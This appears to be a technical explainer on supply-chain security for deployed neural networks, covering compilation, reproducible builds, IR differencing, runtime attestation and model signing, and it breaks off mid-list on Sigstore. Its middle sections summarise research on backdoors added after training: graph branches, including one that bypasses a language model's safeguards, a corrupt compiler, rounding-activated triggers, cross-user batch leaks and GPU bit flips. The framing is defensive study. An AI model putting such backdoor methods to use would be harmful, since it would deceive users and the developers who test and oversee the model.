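# Runtime attestation and CI/CD integration for trained neural network models

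## How a trained model reaches its users and what can be checked on the way

Deploying a neural network means turning the files from training into a service that answers requests. Training produces the weights, the numbers a network has learned. Engineers then export the network in a form that other tools can read, a compiler translates it into machine code for a particular chip, and a server loads the result. Each step rewrites or adds something, so the program that answers users differs from the one the developers tested. Childress, Collyer and Knapp observe in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute in the UK, that teams rarely compare the two.

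Three checks address that gap. A team can compile the model a second time and see whether the result is the same file, in which case the build is reproducible. It can compare the network's structure before and after each compiler step and ask for an explanation of every difference. It can also have the serving machine produce evidence of what it has loaded, which is called runtime attestation. The obvious place for all three checks is the CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipeline, the automated sequence that builds, tests and releases software after each change.

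### From saved weights to an answer

A model with 70 billion parameters, for example, has 140 GB of weights at two bytes per parameter, which the developer saves as a few dozen files. Several much smaller files accompany them: a configuration that specifies the number and size of the layers, a tokenizer that splits text into the numbered pieces the network processes, and a template that wraps each user's message in the markers used in training. To publish the model, the developer uploads all these files to a hub such as Hugging Face, which hosted over 2.5 million public models in February 2026, according to RUSI, a British defence think tank.

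The developer's code, usually written in Python with the PyTorch library, defines the operations that use the weights. Export records those operations as a computational graph, with operations as nodes and the data passing between them as edges. ONNX, an open format for such graphs, stores the operators, shapes and data types so that a network trained in one framework can run in another. Engineers often change the weights during export too. Storing each number in one byte instead of two shrinks the example model to 70 GB and makes it run faster, but then none of its weight files match the ones the developer saved.

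The next step is compilation. A compiler converts the model's graph through a series of intermediate representations (IRs), which lie between the developer's code and machine code. Each step to an IR closer to the hardware is called a lowering. *Introduction to torch.compile and How It Works with vLLM*, by Govedič, Zou and colleagues, describes this process for vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models. PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, first traces the Python code and extracts a graph containing only operations on arrays of numbers. Its second half then rewrites the graph. It fuses several operations into one kernel (a small program for the graphics processor), tunes settings such as the size of the block each kernel handles, and chooses among several libraries for matrix multiplication. vLLM adds more rewriting steps, one of which merges an activation function with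 the rounding operation after it and raises throughput by up to 8 percent.

On a PyTorch benchmark of more than 80 models, rewriting the graph with torch.compile made the code 1.8 to 2 times as fast on average, and vLLM now applies torch.compile by default. But the final graph has fewer nodes than the original, grouped differently, so nobody can match the two line by line.

The route also depends on the chip. SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* describes two routes for the same model. For NVIDIA processors, the compiler emits kernels in a language called Triton, while for Google's TPUs, the same captured graph passes through another intermediate representation, StableHLO, to a separate compiler, XLA. One set of weights can therefore become several programs, and a fault may be in only one of them.

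Some teams compile the model in the release pipeline and ship the finished machine code. With vLLM, the serving machine normally compiles the model when it first starts, and vLLM's developers guarantee that all compilation finishes before the first request. The machine then saves the results, as binary files by default, and Govedič and colleagues advise operators who run many machines to generate this cache once and share it. So the machine code for the 70-billion-parameter model may not exist when its developer publishes the weights, and it may later be copied between machines as a separate file that no record of the weights covers.

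The project's own pages differ on how far operators can rely on that cache. The design page says it is usually safe, but the debugging guide for vLLM says it is "not always correct". The server looks up compiled code by a key computed from settings such as the model's name, and if the key omits a setting that matters, the server can load code compiled for different conditions. The guide adds that in rare cases the compiler produces a wrong kernel, sometimes without an error message.

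The next step is packaging. A container image bundles the server program, its libraries and its settings so that they run the same way on any host. The template and configuration are packaged too, and are easy to overlook. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack in which a malicious developer takes a harmless model, modifies the wrapper code and metadata around it, and uploads the package again. This changes the model's behaviour but leaves the weights and binaries intact. Signed distributions and container checks rarely cover these text files.

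Finally, a server loads the package. The 140 GB example model is too large for the memory of many single accelerators, so the server commonly splits it across several. For each request, the server applies the template, runs the compiled graph once per piece of output text, uses the network's scores to pick each piece, and converts the pieces back into words.

Much can go wrong in these last stages without an attacker, as a series of faults at Anthropic in August and September 2025 shows. InfoQ (2025) reports that the company found three overlapping bugs. A routing error affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. A wrong setting on TPU servers corrupted the output of three models for several days each. A latent bug made the XLA compiler mistranslate the operation that picks the highest-scoring candidates for the next piece of text, which affected requests to Claude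 Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Each bug had different symptoms on different hardware, which made the complaints hard to trace to a cause. Anthropic's incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the incident as resolved on 17 September. The company attributed the problems to infrastructure alone, so a check of the weight files would presumably have passed throughout.

### Why a correct compilation still changes the numbers

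Users of a compiled model cannot simply demand the same outputs as before, because computers round after every addition and the result depends on the order. Half precision, a common two-byte format, keeps 11 binary digits. Between 2,048 and 4,096 it has room only for even integers. Adding the three numbers 2,048, 1 and 1 then gives two answers:

(2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048

2048 + (1 + 1) = 2050

In the first line, 2,049 cannot be represented, so it rounds back to 2,048, and the second 1 is lost the same way. In the second line, the two ones are added together first, so neither is lost. Chips often keep running totals in four bytes, but the same problem then occurs at 16,777,216.

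Each output of a layer in a 70-billion-parameter model is a sum of thousands of products, and the order in which the chip adds them slightly affects the rounded result. A compiler changes that order when it fuses operations or changes the block size. Splitting a layer across several processors also changes it, because each processor computes a partial sum and the server adds these afterwards. vLLM can even compile separate versions for particular batch sizes, in which case the number of other people using the service may determine which kernel handles a request. When two candidate words have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can swap them and change the rest of the answer. Anyone who compares outputs must therefore accept some tolerance, and deliberate changes can fall within it, which is one reason to check files and graphs as well.

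### Digests, signatures and pipelines

A digest is the short output of a cryptographic hash function, and it identifies a file's exact bytes. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns any input, whether one line of text or 140 GB of weights, into a 256-bit digest. Changing a single bit of the input produces a very different digest, and nobody has published a way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 digest. To check a download, a user computes its digest and compares it with the published value.

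The comparison is reliable only if the published digest is authentic. An attacker who can replace the file on a website can usually replace the digest beside it. Digital signatures make such a replacement detectable. The publisher signs the digest with a private key, and anyone who holds the matching public key can confirm that the signature was made with that private key and that the file has not changed since.

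A bare signature doesn't show whether the signer built the file, tested it, or merely passed it on. SLSA's *Software attestations* describes it as a single bit of information, whose meaning the signer and verifier must agree on between themselves. To make the meaning explicit, the signer can instead sign a statement that contains the file's digest and facts about the file, such as the build command and every dependency. A provenance statement is a signed record of how, where and from what someone built a file.

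These records normally come from a CI/CD pipeline. When a developer submits a change, the pipeline fetches the source, builds it, runs the tests and publishes the result if everything passes. A check that can stop the release is called a gate. A new compiler version or an edited template sends the example model through the pipeline again and produces a different package, even if the weights stay the same.

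Attackers also target the pipeline itself. SolarWinds is one of the motivating cases for SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software on its way from source to user. The attackers broke into the SolarWinds build platform and installed an implant that added malicious behaviour during every build, so reviewing only the source could not reveal it. In the Codecov case, the attackers bypassed the build and used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to where users downloaded the program.

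The supply chain for models closely resembles the one for software. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025) argues that attackers have already exploited some of the same weaknesses in open models. The paper's slides show the two supply chains side by side with the same eight threats, replacing "build" with "train" and "package registry" with "model hub". The model diagram goes straight from the trained model to the consumer, but a compiled model goes through a second build after training, often on the consumer's own machine, and that build needs the same protection as training.

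### Two meanings of "attestation"

Security engineers use the word "attestation" for two different things. The signed statement about a file, described in the previous paragraphs, is a software attestation. OpenSSF (2024), an open-source security foundation, describes it as an assertion of fact about an artifact by someone whose identity others can authenticate. It concerns the past, and its validity doesn't depend on whether anyone runs the file.

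Remote attestation provides evidence about a running machine. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues define the standard vocabulary in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. An attester, here the server, produces evidence about itself. A verifier compares that evidence with reference values, the measurements it expects to find, and passes the result to a relying party, which decides whether to trust the server. A measurement is typically a digest of code or data that the machine has loaded. The evidence builds up in layers. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel, and the kernel can then measure an application. For a model server, the chain would have to continue to the weights, the compiled code and the template. The lowest layer usually relies on hardware such as a trusted execution environment, a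 part of the processor isolated from the machine's operator.

Birkholz and colleagues include machine learning among their use cases. A manufacturer wants to keep its model secret, so it releases the decryption key only to devices that pass attestation. Here the model's owner needs assurance about the device, whereas a user who wants to know which model is answering needs assurance about the owner's machine, and possibly about the owner. In both cases, the evidence shows only that the machine is in an expected state. Birkholz and colleagues write of a good state "for some value of 'good'", and whether the expected state is good depends on who chose the reference values.

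### Clean source and a corrupt compiler

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. An attacker can plant one by corrupting the training data, editing the weights, or adding a branch to the model's computational graph. The branch typically has no effect on the output until the trigger appears, so the model's scores on ordinary tests stay the same. Attackers may prefer to add the branch during compilation, when changes to the graph are expected.

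*Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson's 1984 Turing Award lecture, makes the classic argument about this danger in three stages. The first is a program that prints its own source code, which can carry any amount of extra material along with it. The second is a compiler written in its own language. To add a new symbol to the C compiler, such as `\v` for the vertical tab, a programmer writes the character's numeric code, 11, into the source once and compiles it. After that, the source can define `\v` as `\v`. The number remains in the compiled compiler and in every later version compiled with it, even though the source no longer contains it.

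Thompson's last stage applied the same trick to a Trojan horse. He altered the compiler to insert a second password, known to him, whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration that made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled itself. After compiling and installing this version, he could delete both alterations from the source, and the login program would stay compromised through any number of rebuilds from clean code. He concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself" and expected such faults to be harder to detect at lower levels, down to the processor's microcode.

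The argument also applies to compilers for neural networks, and *ImpNet* (2022) provides a working example. *ML models must also think about trusting trust*, a post by the same researchers on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, argues that trust in a model requires assured provenance for the whole chain, including the compiler, the training data and even the order of the data. This is hard to achieve. Childress and colleagues mention a more limited defence called diverse double-compiling, in which a second, independent compiler builds the suspect compiler from its source and the result is used for comparison. It helps as long as the two compilers are not corrupted in the same way.

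### What each check can answer

Thompson's argument sets a limit on the first of the three checks, and the other two have limits of their own.

| Check | Question | What the checker compares | A fault that can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducible build | Did this compiled file come from these weights, this source and this compiler? | Digests of two separate builds | A bug or backdoor in the compiler that both builds share |
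| IR differencing | Did this compiler step change the graph only in ways its purpose explains? | The graph before and after the step | A change made below the last IR under inspection |
| Runtime attestation | Has the machine answering now loaded the released files? | Measurements from the machine and published reference values | Anything already wrong in the released files |

Rebuilding with the same version of XLA would most likely have reproduced the Haiku 3.5 bug exactly, and attestation would have confirmed that the servers were running the faulty program. Of the three checks, only comparing the operation before and after compilation might have exposed the bug, and only if the mistake appeared in a representation that the comparison covered. If someone swaps files on a server after release, attestation can catch the swap, but the other two checks can't because they examine files that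 the server is no longer using.

Childress and colleagues propose using them together in one line near the end of their July 2025 survey, which asks developers to "embed reproducible builds, IR differencing, and runtime attestation in CI/CD pipelines". They elaborate only in a few bullet points under promising research directions. For builds, they suggest deterministic compilation with a chained record of digests, plus diverse double-compiling. For IR differencing, each lowering step would attach a machine-checkable proof that it had opened no new path to the backdoor's target outputs. They use runtime attestation in a narrower sense than usual. Small monitors on the device would hash or attest the critical gating operations, which switch branches of the network on and off, while the model runs. The roadmap lists wider use of reproducible builds and signing at compile time as short-term goals,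 and integration of the compiler, hardware and machine-learning framework as a long-term goal. Childress and colleagues don't describe any built system that combines the three checks or estimate what one would cost.

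## Experiments on models altered after training

Researchers have altered trained models at every stage between training and use: in the exported graph, the compiler, the finished binary and the memory of the serving machine. They usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's intended result, and clean accuracy, which is the share of ordinary inputs that the model still handles correctly. Developers' tests rarely measure anything other than clean accuracy.

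### Extra branches in the graph

In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) hid a backdoor in a model's architecture, the arrangement of operations that use the weights. Attackers had long hidden backdoors in the weights themselves. In the paper's scenario, a developer copies a network's code or downloads a trained image classifier, then uses it directly, fine-tunes it (trains it further on new data), or discards the weights and retrains from scratch.

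The comparison included two attacks on weights. BadNets poisons the training data, and the other attack edits the weights by hand. Both worked on a model in direct use, as did the attack that alters the architecture. On a dataset with ten classes, the network with the altered architecture classified 80.2 percent of clean images correctly, against 81.4 percent for an unmodified one. With the trigger present, it classified 10.0 percent correctly, no better than guessing.

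The three backdoors responded differently to further training. When the researchers fine-tuned a classifier of German traffic signs on Belgian ones, the hand-edited backdoor disappeared after one pass through the data, the BadNets backdoor faded slowly, and the architectural backdoor remained. When they retrained from scratch on a dataset of faces, neither weight attack left a trace, but the architectural backdoor still cut accuracy to chance, and the network labelled every triggered photograph as Will Smith. The operations added by the architectural backdoor contain no learned parameters for training to adjust. However, this first version could only disrupt the network's predictions, and it slightly reduced accuracy on clean inputs.

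Langford, Shumailov and colleagues removed both limits in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (2024). They implemented 12 types of architectural backdoor, some of which force the model to give an answer the attacker chose. All 12 succeeded 100 percent of the time without reducing accuracy on clean inputs. One made the model more than a hundred times slower, which anyone would notice, but the median increase was 5.4 percent in running time and nine lines of code.

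In one check, they trained models with and without the backdoor from the same random seed, and the weights were bit-for-bit identical. A digest of the weight file would therefore match, and a signature that covers only the weights would pass. The signature must also cover the file that defines the graph.

Reading a model's code is not a reliable way to find a backdoor. Langford and colleagues recruited 11 people from a university computer science department, gave them two minutes per model and asked them to point out anything suspicious. They identified the backdoor 37 percent of the time. Childress and colleagues cite this as a result about professional reviewers, but five of the 11 were undergraduates and five were doctoral candidates. Langford and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is too small for statistical tests. Language models did better than the participants at the same task.

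HiddenLayer, a company that sells security products for AI, announced a similar technique called ShadowLogic in *A Novel Method for Implanting Codeless Backdoors in AI Models* (2024). ShadowLogic changes the computational graph without adding executable code, so it also works in formats such as ONNX that users regard as safe. In *Persistent Backdoors*, Ring and Divyanshu (2025) tested it on a small security-camera classifier that detects whether a person is in view. The trigger makes the classifier miss the person. They compared ShadowLogic with a backdoor they had trained into the weights, then fine-tuned both models on clean data.

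| Model | Clean accuracy | Success with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| Graph backdoor | 76.8% | 100% |
| Graph backdoor after fine-tuning | 77.4% | 100% |
| Weight backdoor | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Weight backdoor after fine-tuning | 77.3% | 35.7% |

The unmodified model already gives the attacker's answer for 36 percent of triggered images because it is not very accurate. A short fine-tuning run reduced the weight backdoor to that level, in effect removing it. The test covered one small model and the company sells a scanner, but the result agrees with the two academic studies. *ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) extends the technique to large language models, where the addition to the graph bypasses a model's safeguards against harmful content.

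ShadowLogic also exposes a weakness in IR differencing. Ring and Divyanshu wrote the backdoor into the PyTorch model, converted the model to ONNX, and then converted that to TensorRT, NVIDIA's format for fast inference. The backdoor worked after each conversion. Comparing the graphs before and after either conversion would have found no unexplained branch, because the branch was already in the PyTorch model. Defenders need to start the comparison from a design they trust, and Childress and colleagues recommend that developers keep the original specification for this purpose. They also warn that simple graph inspection often misses logic spread across many layers.

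### One user's request reaching another's

Graphics processors work most efficiently on many inputs at once, so a server commonly runs requests from several users through the model together in a batch. Each user's answer should depend only on that user's input. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) showed that a few extra operators in the model's graph can break this separation. The attacker first gets an altered model onto the server, then sends an ordinary-looking request that contains the trigger and is batched with another user's request.

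Küchler and colleagues describe three attacks. "Get" gives the attacker a copy of the other user's answer, and "Set" replaces that answer with one the attacker controls. The researchers ran no experiments on these two because both copy data from one position in the batch to another and so work whenever the trigger fires. "Steer" pushes the model's internal state in a chosen direction. It is less certain to work, but unlike the other two, it can make the model repeat the other user's question, which the attacker may then read.

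The steering experiments used three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In one version of the test, the attack made Gemma-2B-IT repeat the user's input in 88 percent of cases, Apertus-8B in 99 percent and Qwen2-VL-2B in 100 percent. Without the attack, the rates were between 5 and 8 percent. The attack results are for the best choice of layer. A poor choice reduced Gemma's rate to 7 percent, but an attacker can try every layer before publishing the model.

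Targeting a specific victim is harder because the attacker does not decide who shares the batch. Küchler and colleagues consider untargeted eavesdropping and phishing more realistic. They also think third parties who convert models to other formats and re-upload them are a more likely source of the attack than employees of large AI companies, whose code goes through review.

Their scenario assumes an honest compiler and a server that batches correctly. Runtime attestation would therefore pass if the reference values had been computed from the altered model. A trusted execution environment might not help either, because the data leak inside the model, where the hardware's isolation does not apply. The place to look for such leaks is the model's graph, and the same researchers built a checker that can prove some graphs free of them.

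### A compiler that adds the branch

Comparing the model with a trusted design before compilation might have revealed the changes in the experiments described so far. *ImpNet* (2022) made that check ineffective by corrupting only the compiler and leaving the data, weights and architecture clean. It modified TVM, a widely used open-source compiler for neural networks, to add a trigger detector to every model it compiled and a switch that replaced the output when the detector fired.

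The paper describes three ways such a compiler could reach a victim. The victim might download a model that someone else has already compiled, or install a compiler binary without checking it against the source. Or the attacker might contribute support for a new chip or optimisation to an open-source compiler and hide the extra code in that contribution. The last route depends on how carefully the project's maintainers review what they accept.

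The attack succeeded on 100 percent of triggered inputs, for both images and text, and clean accuracy did not fall. Testing is unlikely to reveal it. The image trigger has 300 bits of entropy, so a defender who knew its general style would still face 2^300 possibilities. The text trigger is much weaker, at about 22 bits, or roughly 4.8 million possibilities, but it does not appear anywhere in Wikipedia, so ordinary test data would not activate it.

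The researchers also tested whether a defender could find the backdoor. They compiled BERT, a language model, with the corrupted compiler and examined the result in Ghidra, a tool that translates machine code into readable code. The top level of the program looked the same as in a clean build. One lower-level function of 12,000 lines had grown by about 600 lines, in a program of several tens of thousands of lines. Three added functions had names that hinted at what they did, but an attacker who distributes the compiled file can strip the names, and 114 functions in the same file had no meaningful names anyway. The researchers concluded that someone who knows the precise attack can find the backdoor in the binary, but that finding it is intractable in general.

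Most existing defences would not have helped, because they examine the training data or the weights, or query the model to look for triggers, and none of these methods would find a usable trace. The researchers also considered running every request twice, once with a little random noise added to disrupt the trigger. This doubles the computation, and a more robust trigger would still work despite the noise.

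The researchers object that a signature proves only that the model came from someone with access to the key. A developer with a corrupt compiler will unknowingly sign a corrupted model, and every user will verify the signature successfully. The researchers write that users who rely on signing "have to trust their whole supply chain too". They call signing one part of a larger strategy and urge users of safety-critical models to reject precompiled models and proprietary compilers that outsiders cannot verify.

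Rebuilding could expose the attack if the second builder used a clean copy of the compiler, because the two files would then differ. Rebuilding would fail if the malicious code had entered the official source, since both builders would compile with it. IR differencing is more likely to work here than against ShadowLogic. The researchers inserted the branch into TVM's highest-level graph just before the next lowering, so comparing the graph before and after the insertion would show operators with no legitimate purpose. But the comparison tool must be independent of the compiler, which could otherwise print a clean graph for inspection and compile a different one. An attacker can also insert the branch at a lower level. The researchers attempted this in TVM's next representation, with a version designed to evade static analysis, and gave up only because TVM lacked a feature it needed.

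### An unmodified compiler that activates a backdoor

*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents DcL-BD, an attack that works through unmodified official compilers. The attacker publishes a model that behaves well before it is compiled. The victim downloads the model, tests it and scans it for backdoors without finding any. After the victim compiles it, the compiled version responds to the trigger, while the original does not.

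Such an attack is possible because "the same model" can mean several things. Chen and colleagues define three kinds of equivalence for classifiers. M is the original model and C is the compiled one. Each produces a score for every category, and argmax picks the category with the highest score.

- Semantic equivalence: M(x) = C(x) for every possible input x.
- Decision equivalence: argmax M(x) = argmax C(x) for every possible input x.
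- Observable decision equivalence: argmax M(x) = argmax C(x) for every x in a finite test set.

The first definition requires the scores to match exactly, while the second requires only the final label to be the same. Nobody can try every possible image, so in practice a developer checks the third definition.

The researchers tested three compilers, torch.compile, TVM and ONNX Runtime, against these standards. They compiled three image classifiers for an Intel processor and an NVIDIA graphics processor, then ran 100 test images through each original model and its compiled version. No compiled model reproduced all of the original's scores exactly, so none of the compilers achieved semantic equivalence. But the largest differences were below a millionth and every label matched, so all the compilations were correct by the usual test.

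A small network from the paper shows where the differences come from. TVM fuses its two operations and works out the constants in advance:

M(x) = ((0.1 × x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0

C(x) = 0.1 × x + 0.2

The two formulas are mathematically equivalent, but the 0.2 in the second is the stored result of 0.3 − 0.1, which is 0.19999999999999998 in eight-byte floating-point arithmetic. For an input of 1, the original therefore returns 0.30000000000000004 and the compiled version returns 0.3.

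DcL-BD amplifies a difference of this size. The attacker tunes the published weights so that, for triggered inputs only, a value inside the network falls just below an activation function's threshold in the original model and just above it in the compiled one. The function passes on nothing below its threshold, so a signal reaches the later layers only in the compiled model. The attacker has trained those layers to respond to the signal with the chosen label.

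Chen and colleagues tested six image models with the three compilers on both kinds of hardware, for 36 combinations. Before compilation, the trigger did no better than chance, and four backdoor detectors rated the models about as harmless as clean ones. After compilation, the attack success rate was 100 percent in 20 combinations, between 99.88 and 99.99 percent in 12, and just under 97 percent in the other four. The original and compiled models assigned the same label to at least 99.91 percent of clean images. The attack success rate was also 100 percent with two other compilers, including TensorRT, and 99 percent on the language models BERT and RoBERTa.

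The attacker can target a single compiler. In one test, the backdoor worked on 99.79 percent of triggered images when torch.compile built the model for the GPU, but stayed at chance level in the five other combinations of compiler and hardware. A team that tests with one compiler and releases with another could miss the backdoor.

Unlike an extra branch, this backdoor depends on precise weight values, which fine-tuning disturbs. After the researchers fine-tuned three models, the backdoor's success rate fell from about 100 percent to 24, 18 and 5 percent, still above the 10, 10 and 1 percent for clean models.

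In a second experiment, this time without an attacker, Chen and colleagues used torch.compile to compile 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, one of which had over 220 million downloads. For each model, they searched for an image whose two leading categories were almost tied, because a tiny rounding difference can change the label of such an image. When the label did change, they replaced as many pixels as possible with random values, keeping only those needed for the label to flip in at least 80 percent of trials. They call the remaining pixels a natural trigger and found one in 31 of the 100 models.

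The finding shows that decision equivalence fails in popular models as well as in sabotaged ones. But "trigger" is too strong a word for these patterns, since nobody planted them and many pixels had to stay fixed. The researchers also started with inputs on which the model was undecided, so 31 in 100 is not an estimate of how often compilation changes an answer for an ordinary user.

DcL-BD is especially difficult for IR differencing because the compiler works correctly. A reviewer who asked why M changed to C in the example above would correctly be told that the compiler merged two operations and combined their constants, as it would for any model. A proof tool that treats the values as real numbers would certify the step. The graph gains no branch or unexplained operator, and the attacker contributes only ordinary-looking numbers that were already in the weight file.

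To catch the attack, a comparison would have to calculate how much rounding error each rewrite can introduce and show that an error of that size can never push a value across a threshold and change the answer. Chen and colleagues considered an existing method for verifying compiler steps in MLIR, a framework for building compilers, but found that it focuses on logical mistakes, and they leave verifying numerical deviations to future work. Rebuilding wouldn't help, since a compiler that hasn't been tampered with will produce the same vulnerable file again, and attestation would confirm that the server had loaded it. A server could also run some live requests through the uncompiled model, but this would reveal the attack only if one of those requests contained the trigger.

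### Changes to weights already in memory

A server may load the right files and still run a different model later. *ImpNet* surveys earlier attacks, including one by Qi and colleagues that overwrites part of a model's parameters while the model is running. The attack succeeded on 96.1 percent of triggered images and reduced clean accuracy by 0.3 percent. However, the attacker needs some control over the operating system, which would also allow many other attacks.

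With a Rowhammer attack, an attacker can change data without permission to write to it. Memory chips store bits as electric charges in rows of cells, and accessing one row very rapidly can drain charge from neighbouring rows until a bit flips. Researchers had studied this effect for years in computers' main memory. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated it for the first time on a separate graphics processor, an NVIDIA A6000 with GDDR6 memory.

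"GPUHammer: Rowhammer Attacks on GPU Memories are Practical" reports only eight bit flips across the four memory banks attacked, but a single flip cut the accuracy of each of the five image classifiers tested by 56 to 80 percentage points. One flip can do this much damage because half precision uses five bits of every weight for an exponent, and changing the highest of these from 0 to 1 multiplies a small weight by 65,536. A weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768, which is far larger than the values added to it.

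Two assumptions limit Lin and colleagues' attack. The attacker must be able to run programs on the same graphics processor as the victim, which can happen when cloud customers take turns on one device. The memory's error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits that let the hardware detect and repair small errors, must also be off. Some cloud providers let customers turn ECC off, which frees memory and can speed up the processor. The experiment sabotaged the classifiers by making them less accurate and did not plant a backdoor, so an operator who monitored accuracy would notice.

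The Hacker News (2026) reports on three attacks published in April 2026 that go considerably further: GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge. GPUBreach flips bits in the graphics processor's page tables, which record where each program's data are in memory. This lets an unprivileged program read and write anywhere in the processor's memory. The program can then exploit flaws in NVIDIA's driver to take over the host computer. ThaiCERT's *GPUBreach Technique Exploits GPU Bit-Flips to Achieve Root-Level System Compromise* (2026) rates GPUBreach as more severe than the earlier techniques.

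There are also far more bit flips than in the first experiment. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* gives GeForge's totals as 1,171 on an RTX 3060 and 202 on an RTX 6000. Unlike the other two attacks, GPUBreach works even with the IOMMU switched on. The IOMMU is a hardware unit that restricts which parts of main memory a device can reach. According to CyberInsider's *New GPUBreach attack achieves root access via memory corruption*, the University of Toronto team behind GPUBreach informed NVIDIA in November 2025 and the major cloud providers later.

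GPUHammer's random bit flips can damage a model's weights in memory, but its successors give an attacker more control. An attacker who can write anywhere in the processor's memory, as they allow, could in principle replace chosen weights or the compiled code and plant a working backdoor. All the reported flips are in GDDR6 memory. NVIDIA's A100 and H100 server processors use high-bandwidth memory, so the results do not carry over to them directly.

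File checks cannot detect these changes to weights in memory, because the files stay the same. Ordinary attestation also fails to detect them if the machine measures the model only once, on loading, and keeps reporting the old digest. The machine would have to measure the weights again while it runs. The small monitors that Childress and colleagues propose would do so for selected operations, but they would not detect a flipped weight elsewhere. An attacker who takes over the host may also be able to interfere with the measuring software, unless separate trusted hardware protects it.

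### Attacks and the checks that could notice them

All these studies show that an attack is possible, but they don't measure how often attacks happen. The researchers built the sabotaged models themselves, and none of the experiments involved a real victim. Estimating how often altered models turn up in public would take scans of model hubs.

None of the teams ran all three checks against its own attack, so the entries in the table below are inferred from the point at which each change happens. The table also includes a case from *ImpNet*'s survey of earlier work, in which Li and colleagues reverse-engineered a finished binary and added a backdoor to it. This is the only attack in the table that a rebuild detects with no condition other than a reproducible build.

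| Attack | Experiments | Reproducible build | IR differencing | Runtime attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch added to the graph before compilation | Langford and colleagues; Ring and Divyanshu; Küchler and colleagues | No: both builds start from the altered graph | Only in comparison with a trusted original design | No, if the altered model is the official release |
| Branch added by a corrupt compiler | *ImpNet* | Only if the second builder's compiler is clean | Yes, if the tool is independent and covers the level where the branch enters | No, if the developer releases the corrupted file |
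| Backdoor activated by an honest compiler's rounding | Chen and colleagues | No: the same file results | No, unless the comparison also bounds rounding errors | No |
| Finished binary edited after the build | Li and colleagues | Yes | No: the edit comes after the last IR | Yes, if the reference value comes from the clean build |
| Weights changed in memory | Lin and colleagues | No | No | Only if the machine measures the weights again while running |

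## Specifications for signing a model and recording its build

Users need a trustworthy record of a released model's original files to detect whether someone has edited them. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, describes an open format for that record. An OMS signature covers the files in a release but doesn't record how they were built. A release pipeline therefore also needs a build record, which other formats provide.

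### Signing several files as one model

Suppose a release consists of three weight shards (the files into which the developer has split the weights), a tokenizer and a configuration file. The signing tool then takes four steps:

1. It computes a digest of each of the five files.
2. It lists the file names and digests in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the publisher's private key.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the material for checking the signature in a separate file, a detached bundle. The model files stay as they were.

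Suppose someone changes one character of the configuration file after the model is signed. Many language models add a small constant, such as 1e-05, before a division to avoid dividing by zero. Changing the 5 to a 1 turns 0.00001 into 0.1, which is ten thousand times as large and probably enough to distort the output. The file's size stays the same. The table shows what a verifier would find, using invented digests cut to eight characters.

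| File | Digest in the signed manifest | Digest recomputed before use |
|---|---|---|
| weights-1-of-3 | 5e1c09a7 | 5e1c09a7 |
| weights-2-of-3 | c83f4d12 | c83f4d12 |
| weights-3-of-3 | 09b7e65f | 09b7e65f |
| tokenizer.json | f2a6138c | f2a6138c |
| config.json | 27d0be94 | 8b51f3c6 |

The verifier checks the signature on the manifest, then recomputes the files' digests and compares them with those in the manifest. If any digest differs, the whole model fails verification. An attacker who changed a file could not hide the change by updating its digest in the manifest, because the signature would no longer match. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates verification on a two-billion-parameter model, where deleting the configuration file produced the error "Signature mismatch".

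Signing each file separately would be weaker because, as Red Hat points out, users could then mix validly signed files from different releases into a combination that nobody had tested. A manifest also lets a verifier check only the files it will load, which helps when a hub stores the same model in several formats. The tool can hash pieces of very large files in parallel. Sigstore's *Releases* gives a default piece size of 1 GB, so 140 GB of weights would yield about 140 digests.

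Verification also needs a rule for files added after signing. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, a guide to signing instruction folders for AI agents in the same format, recommends strict verification, which fails if the folder contains any unsigned file. The tool also has an option to ignore unsigned files. An operator whose server writes compiled code into the model's folder might well turn this option on, but the check would then miss a compiled file an attacker had added.

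According to Sigstore's notes, the command-line program in version 1.0 of the tool could detect a bad signature but still print that verification had passed and exit with a success code. Pipeline gates usually check only that code, so a gate built on this version could have let altered models through. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug. A team that adopts the tool should test that its gate blocks the release of a deliberately damaged model.

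NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* shows how to verify the signature of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The user looks up which version a container will load, downloads that version with its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and runs one command. But the command verifies only this new download, while the container fetches its own copy and checks it with ordinary checksums. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends verifying a model just before it is loaded from disk into memory, which would cover the copy used to serve users.

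### Long-lived keys and ten-minute certificates

A signature is useful only if the verifier knows whose key made it. Traditionally, a certificate authority confirms the owner of a key in a certificate that lasts for years. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, points out that the publisher must protect the private key all that time and sign everything again before the certificate expires. It adds that if the key leaks, every verifier has to learn that it is no longer valid, and such revocation works poorly at scale.

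Sigstore's alternative is a new key for each signature. A training pipeline, for example, would go through these steps:

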